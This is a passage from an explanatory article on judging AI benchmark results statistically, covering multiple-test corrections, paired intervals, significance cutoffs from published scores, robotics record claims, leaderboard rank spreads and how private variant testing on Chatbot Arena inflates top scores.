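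In simulations with 50 runs per method, the rule accepted about 5% of the gains that were pure noise and missed about 30% of the worthwhile ones. Requiring the difference between averages to match a typical published improvement produced fewer false gains but missed about 90% of the real ones. The second condition is fairly lenient because it only requires that the data don't rule out 0.75. A method with an interval from 0.52 to 0.80 passes, although its true chance of winning could be 55%. The rule also requires the evaluator to be able to retrain the methods. For finished models behind a paid service, Bouthillier and colleagues note that the test data are the only source of variation left to study.

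### Several rivals or datasets at once

Each additional test raises the chance of a false finding. If a paper runs 12 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the methods differ, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

*Latent Cache Flow* (2026), on letting language models pass information to each other without text, compares three versions of its method with a rival on four benchmarks. Its table marks five gains as significant, with a note that the markers are not corrected for multiple tests. The simplest correction, *Bonferroni*, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, here 12, to give 0.0042. Four of the five gains have p-values below 0.001 and remain significant, while the fifth, between 0.001 and 0.01, may not. The tests are also one-sided and can detect only gains, so they could not show whether the smallest version's 4.2-point loss on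 one benchmark was significant.

*Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni but misses fewer real differences. With 12 comparisons, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* method limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, which suits tables with many comparisons. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) applied it to McNemar tests between every pair of models it evaluated.

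Software can now do most of these calculations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python package that takes a table of per-question scores, including the output of HELM and the EleutherAI harness. It calculates paired tests, confidence intervals based on resampling whole groups, and Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg corrections. In a demonstration on nine models' MMLU scores from the Llama 3 report, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs.

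Without the correction, all three gaps would have been significant, with p-values of 0.02 to 0.03 under the ordinary formula. The tests also had to be unpaired because the models' individual answers are not public. Wang found that on most benchmarks, pairing reduces the standard error of a gap by about 30%, to about the standard error of one model's score. If that holds here, all three gaps would probably be significant in a paired test.

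Counting wins across several datasets ignores how certain each win is. In an invented example by Miller, one model leads on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and trails by 2.5 on the third, but only the loss is significant. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for comparing methods across datasets, needs more datasets than most papers have. With five, its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0625, even if the new method wins on all five. For comparisons on only a few datasets, Bouthillier and colleagues point to a proposal to accept a method only if it improves on every dataset, with a correction for the number of tests.

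### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

*DRBENCHER* (2026) tested AI models on 268 questions that require looking up facts and calculating with them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.243. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because the 95% interval for the gap, estimated from the p-value, is roughly −1.2 to 4.6 points. At the upper end, Claude would solve a quarter more questions than Gemini. The interval is approximate because the test used the majority vote of three runs.

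To claim that two methods are equal, researchers first have to decide which differences are too small to matter. Williams recommends a Bayesian approach, which calculates how probable each possible gap is, given the data. Suppose nobody cares about a difference of less than one point between A and B. With no prior preference for either method, the 0.7-point gap and its standard error of 1.13 give these probabilities:

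- B is better by more than a point: 39%.
- The difference is less than a point either way: 54%.
- A is better by more than a point: 7%.

Williams draws a conclusion only if one of the three reaches a threshold such as 95%, so this comparison is undecided. Even if A and B had scored the same, fitting the 95% interval within one point of zero would take about 5,000 questions at the same rate of disagreement.

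### The objection to yes-or-no verdicts

Significance tests encourage people to sort results into real and not real. A result with a p-value of 0.049 is marked significant and one with 0.051 isn't, although the evidence is practically the same. Williams quotes the American Statistical Association's warnings that a p-value is not the probability that there is no difference and does not measure the size or importance of an effect. If A and B disagreed as often as before, a gap of 0.3 points would be significant on 100,000 questions. Even if the true gap equals the observed one, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has only an even chance of reaching significance in an identical new study.

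The usual advice is to report the gap with its interval. Miller suggests a table with a row for each comparison, giving the difference, its paired standard error, the 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. Readers can then check whether the interval includes zero and see how large or small the gain could be.

The interval has to be for the difference between the two models' scores. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes declaring no winner in a ranking while two models' own intervals overlap. Its intervals describe the randomness of repeated answers to a fixed set of questions. The rule is very cautious if applied to question-sampling intervals. A and B each have an interval of about ±2.8 points, so B would need a lead of about 5.6 points under this rule, while the paired interval excludes zero at a lead of about 2.2 points.

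B's developers could write: "B − A = +0.7 points (95% interval −1.5 to 2.9, paired by question; 67 questions right for B only, 60 for A only; one run of each)." This is little help in choosing the more accurate model. But if B is cheaper to run, the lower end of the interval is useful because it shows that switching to B is unlikely to lower accuracy by more than about 1.5 points.

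## What published scores alone can show about rank

B's developers usually won't have A's individual answers. Without them, they know the totals, 713 for A and 720 for the sixth run of B, but not $a$, the number of questions that only A got right, or $b$, the number that only B got right. From the totals, they can calculate only the difference, $b-a=7$.

Dividing the gap by its paired standard error gives the test statistic

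$$z=\frac{b-a}{\sqrt{a+b-(b-a)^2/n}} .$$

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, which checks only whether B is better, the result is significant if $z$ exceeds 1.645. Each of these patterns of answers would produce scores of 71.3% and 72.0%.

| Pattern | $a$ | $b$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gets everything right that A does, and seven more | 0 | 7 | 2.66 |
| The models disagree on 127 questions | 60 | 67 | 0.62 |
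| No question defeats both models | 280 | 287 | 0.29 |

The gain is significant in the first row and far from it in the other two, so the printed scores can't settle the matter.

### Two cutoffs

Published scores alone can sometimes show whether a gain is significant, if the gain is small or large enough. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, calculated two cutoffs. A gain below the lower cutoff can't be significant, whatever the pattern of answers, and a gain at or above the upper cutoff always is.

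Suppose B leads by $L$ questions. The standard error grows with the number of disagreements, so the pattern most favourable to B has as few as possible, with $a=0$ and $b=L$. The gain is then significant if

$$L > 1.645\sqrt{L-\frac{L^2}{n}} .$$

The last term is tiny here. If we drop it, squaring both sides and dividing by $L$ gives $L>2.71$, so B needs a lead of at least three questions, or 0.3 points.

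The least favourable pattern has as many disagreements as possible. A gets 287 questions wrong and B gets $287-L$ wrong. If no question defeats both models, each of those errors is a disagreement, which makes $574-L$ in total. The condition becomes

$$L > 1.645\sqrt{574-L-\frac{L^2}{n}} .$$

A lead of 38 questions just fails, because the right-hand side is 38.03, but a lead of 39 passes. So B would have to score at least 75.2%, 3.9 points above A, to prove a significant gain from the averages alone. Its actual lead of 0.7 points lies between the cutoffs.

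The cutoffs for other tests follow in the same way.

| Questions | A's score | No pattern is significant below | Every pattern is significant from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 71.3% | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 71.3% | 0.03 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 98.0% | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The lower cutoff is three questions in every row. The upper cutoff, in points, shrinks as the test grows. It also shrinks as A approaches 100%, because two models with few errors can disagree on only a few questions.

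The normal approximation is inaccurate with so few disagreements, so it sets the lower cutoff too low. The exact test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. Three wins and no losses have a probability of 1 in 8, and four wins 1 in 16, so B needs five wins without a loss (1 in 32) to get below 5%. That raises the lower cutoff to 0.5 points, while the upper one stays at about 4 points.

The upper cutoff allows for a pattern that hardly ever happens, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. If A's and B's errors overlapped only as often as expected by chance, a lead of 3.3 points would be enough. With the overlap that Wang found on most benchmarks, which cuts the standard error by about 30%, a lead of about 2.3 points would be enough. Both figures are reasonable guides, but they assume an amount of overlap that readers can't confirm from the printed scores.

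### Record claims in robotics

Jiang and colleagues applied the cutoffs to benchmarks on which a *policy*, the program that controls a robot, attempts tasks in simulation. These benchmarks have several tasks with a fixed number of trials each, so the test statistic adds up the variation within each task. In the most favourable pattern, all the extra successes still fall in one task, so the lower cutoff remains about three successes. For the upper cutoff, a computer search tries every way of dividing the two policies' total successes among the tasks and keeps the one with the most variance.

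LIBERO, for example, tests whether a robot arm can follow written instructions, using suites of 10 tasks with 50 trials each. If the previous best policy succeeded in 95% of a suite's 500 trials, a gain below 0.6 points could never be significant, and a gain of 2.2 points or more always would be.

If an averaged score doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes, the audit rounds it to the nearest possible count. Some papers test the two policies on separate random draws of the trials. The cutoffs are still valid for these papers, but a test designed for separate samples could settle more of the results that fall between the cutoffs.

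For each paper that claimed a record, the audit compared the new score with the previous best that the paper itself listed. These are the shares of claims that were provably significant:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Provably significant |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | following instructions with a robot arm | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | real robot setups recreated in simulation | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | kitchen tasks | 53.3% |
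| RoboTwin 2.0 | tasks for two arms | 73.7% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 having fewer published results, which leaves larger gaps between scores. LIBERO is crowded, with 79 papers reporting results on it in March 2026 alone, and its scores are close to the ceiling. The best published score on one suite is 99.8%, or one failure in 500 trials. A significant gain would require at least three fewer failures, so no later paper can show a significant improvement on that suite.

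The other 80% of LIBERO claims are unproven but not necessarily false. A gain between the cutoffs would be significant under some patterns of successes and not under others, and the data behind the claims may show which case applies. Even a gain below the lower cutoff can be real. A policy that truly succeeds once more in every 500 trials is better, but the test is too small to show it.

Provable gains also need care, because the cutoffs account only for the limited number of trials and are valid only if the researchers didn't use the test results to choose which score to report. When Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on LIBERO, the final checkpoints averaged 95.1% over four suites, and the best checkpoints, chosen on the test trials, averaged 97.6%. That 2.5-point difference is larger than the 2.2-point cutoff in the example above, so checkpoint selection alone could make a tie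 look like a provable gain.

They ask benchmark owners to state which gap counts as an improvement and to require the result of every trial. Rerunning an old policy may not recover those results. When they changed only the computer's processor, the simulation diverged on all ten LIBERO tasks they compared, and the robot's actions also changed on five.

### Leaderboards with one attempt between first and second

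A leaderboard turns small gaps into ranks, and people remember the ranks. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard listed 13 entries in June 2026. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI was first with 83.4%, and Claude 5 Fable in Anthropic's Claude Code was second with 83.1%. The benchmark has 89 tasks and requires at least five attempts at each. If both entries made exactly five, the scores correspond to 371 and 370 successes in 445 attempts.

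The lead is equally narrow in a separate ranking. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27%. These scores fit 234 and 233 successes in 267 attempts (three at each task), a difference of one attempt.

Terminal-Bench prints a margin beside each score but still numbers the entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has printed a *rank spread* beside each rank since November 2025. It follows from the models' confidence intervals:

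- best possible rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end;
- worst possible rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

Applied to the top five entries of the June Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the formula gives these spreads.

| Entry | Score (%) | Printed rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 83.4 ± 2.2 | 1 | 1–4 |
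| Claude 5 Fable, Claude Code | 83.1 ± 2.0 | 2 | 1–4 |
| Claude 5 Fable, Terminus 2 | 80.4 ± 2.3 | 3 | 1–5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 78.9 ± 2.5 | 4 | 1–7 |
| GPT-5.5, Terminus 2 | 78.2 ± 2.4 | 5 | 3–7 |

A rank spread is only as reliable as the margins used to compute it. With 445 independent attempts, the margin for the first entry would be ±3.5 points, so the printed ±2.2 probably covers only variation between reruns, as on the 2.0 leaderboard that Messing studied. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* is clearer about its leaderboard for software tasks, explaining that the margins are 95% binomial intervals over 730 problems.

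Checking whether separate intervals overlap is also a crude way to compare models that answered the same questions. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) instead run a paired test between every two models, using Holm's correction for the number of tests. For each model, they count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. If a leaderboard has 20 models, and 3 are significantly better than a given model and 12 significantly worse, that model's rank is between 4th and 8th.

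They also tested the common shortcut of resampling the data many times and recording how each model's rank changes. In simulations without ties, the resulting intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time. When some models were equally good, coverage fell to 66%, while the paired method stayed at 98%. Resampling starts from the observed scores, so it keeps favouring whichever of the equal models happened to score higher, which matters most for ties near the top of a leaderboard.

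### Shared ranks and bold type

Some leaderboards give entries with different scores the same rank. In Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a test of how well agents answer questions about a codebase, one entry is first with 45.43, and the next five, with scores from 40.8 to 31.2, share second place. The entry after them, with 30.0, is seventh.

The shared rank avoids false precision among the five, but it ties entries 9.6 points apart while separating entries 1.2 points apart by five ranks. The leaderboard probably compares each entry with the highest in its group and starts a new group when the gap becomes clear. Any such rule has this problem, because X may be indistinguishable from Y, and Y from Z, while X is clearly better than Z. Reporting a rank spread for each entry avoids the need to divide entries into groups.

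Bold type in a results table raises the same issue. Bolding only the highest score would mark B's 72.0 and leave A's 71.3 plain, although the two scores can't show which model is better. It is more informative to bold the highest score and every score that isn't significantly lower, and to state the test in the caption. With only averages available, the upper cutoff can serve as the test. B's developers would then bold both rows, and any other baseline at 68.0% or above that answered the same 1,000 questions. Many authors will find this excessive, and they can instead leave out the bold type without losing any information.

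### Why the top entry is probably overrated

The top-ranked score usually reflects some luck as well as a good method, for the same reason that the best of five seeds overstates a method's performance. The next paper then has to beat an inflated score, and if it succeeds, its own score is likely to be inflated too.

A developer who enters more models has more chances to come first by luck. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which $n$ developers each enter one model. The models are equally good, so each developer has a $1/n$ chance of coming first. If one developer enters $k$ copies instead of one, its chance rises to $k/(k+n-1)$. With ten developers, entering five copies raises it from 10% to 36%.

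Arena's top models are close enough in strength that entering an extra copy of a model can improve its rank. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-ranked model won only 58% of its votes against the twentieth. They simulated votes using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. In the simulation, some models gained seven or more places when one extra copy was entered and the better-placed of the two was counted.

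### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A less visible version of entering copies is for a company to test many variants anonymously on the site and publish only one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In battles they collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

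For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers submitted the same model to LMArena twice under different names to test the effect of repeated entries. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is right about the scores, but the leaderboard ranked models by those scores, so a company free to publish only the higher-scoring copy would have gained four places from that noise.

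The two sides disagree much more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The operators objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and that this spread determines the size of the gain. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

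A rough calculation gives a result closer to the operators' figure. The two identical copies had margins of about ±20 points, so their standard errors were around 10. The best of 27 identical models should score about two standard errors, or 20 points, above its true strength. The bias would be smaller with more votes per variant. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of a company's gain from choosing among them comes from picking a better model. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. One pair of scores isn't enough to tell how much of that difference was real.

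The operators also pointed out that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found this unsatisfying because the company can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. The unpublished scores would also have helped readers judge how reliably the company builds good models.

### Rules that limit selection

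Fresh votes remove the bias, as a separate test set does. In 2025, the operators promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every company may test several variants, and any score from private testing is preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive. The policy still does not require anyone to publish the number of variants behind a score.

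How well this works depends on what happens to the old votes. If they stay in the score, the bias shrinks only as their share of all votes falls. After 3,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of the bias would remain. Dropping the old votes would remove the bias at once.

Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including permanent publication of every private variant's score and a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. Hays and colleagues propose asking each developer to rank its own models in advance. The leaderboard then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. A developer that submits two identical copies of a model has to rank one first before the votes come in. If the other copy scores higher by luck, its score is lowered to match the first, so the second copy brings almost no advantage. Developers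 could still rank their models dishonestly, for instance to protect an open-weight model that competes in a separate category. One version of the proposal therefore ignores the developer's order wherever it clearly conflicts with the votes.

Benchmarks with fixed tasks can reduce the effect of luck by requiring repeated runs. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, the instructions for Terminal-Bench 2.1, requires at least five attempts at every task and forbids custom time limits and extra resources. If the first entry's ±2.2 is a 95% interval for rerun variation, a single run through the tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Submitting ten single runs and keeping the best would then add about 3.9 points from luck. With five attempts per task, the gain falls to about 1.7 points, but each submission takes five times as much computing.

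Submitted runs become public, and developers generally can't edit or delete them, so they can't drop the bad ones after submitting. They can still run the benchmark several times and submit only the best set.

Selection can also happen after submission, when a website summarizes a leaderboard. Epoch AI states that its *Terminal-Bench* page lists only the best combination of agent and model for each model. Conn (2026), in *DeltaSelect*, notes that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5.5 by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A model entered with four harnesses therefore has an advantage in such a list over one entered with a single harness. Epoch AI's chart shows every submitted run, so readers can check how many attempts each model had.
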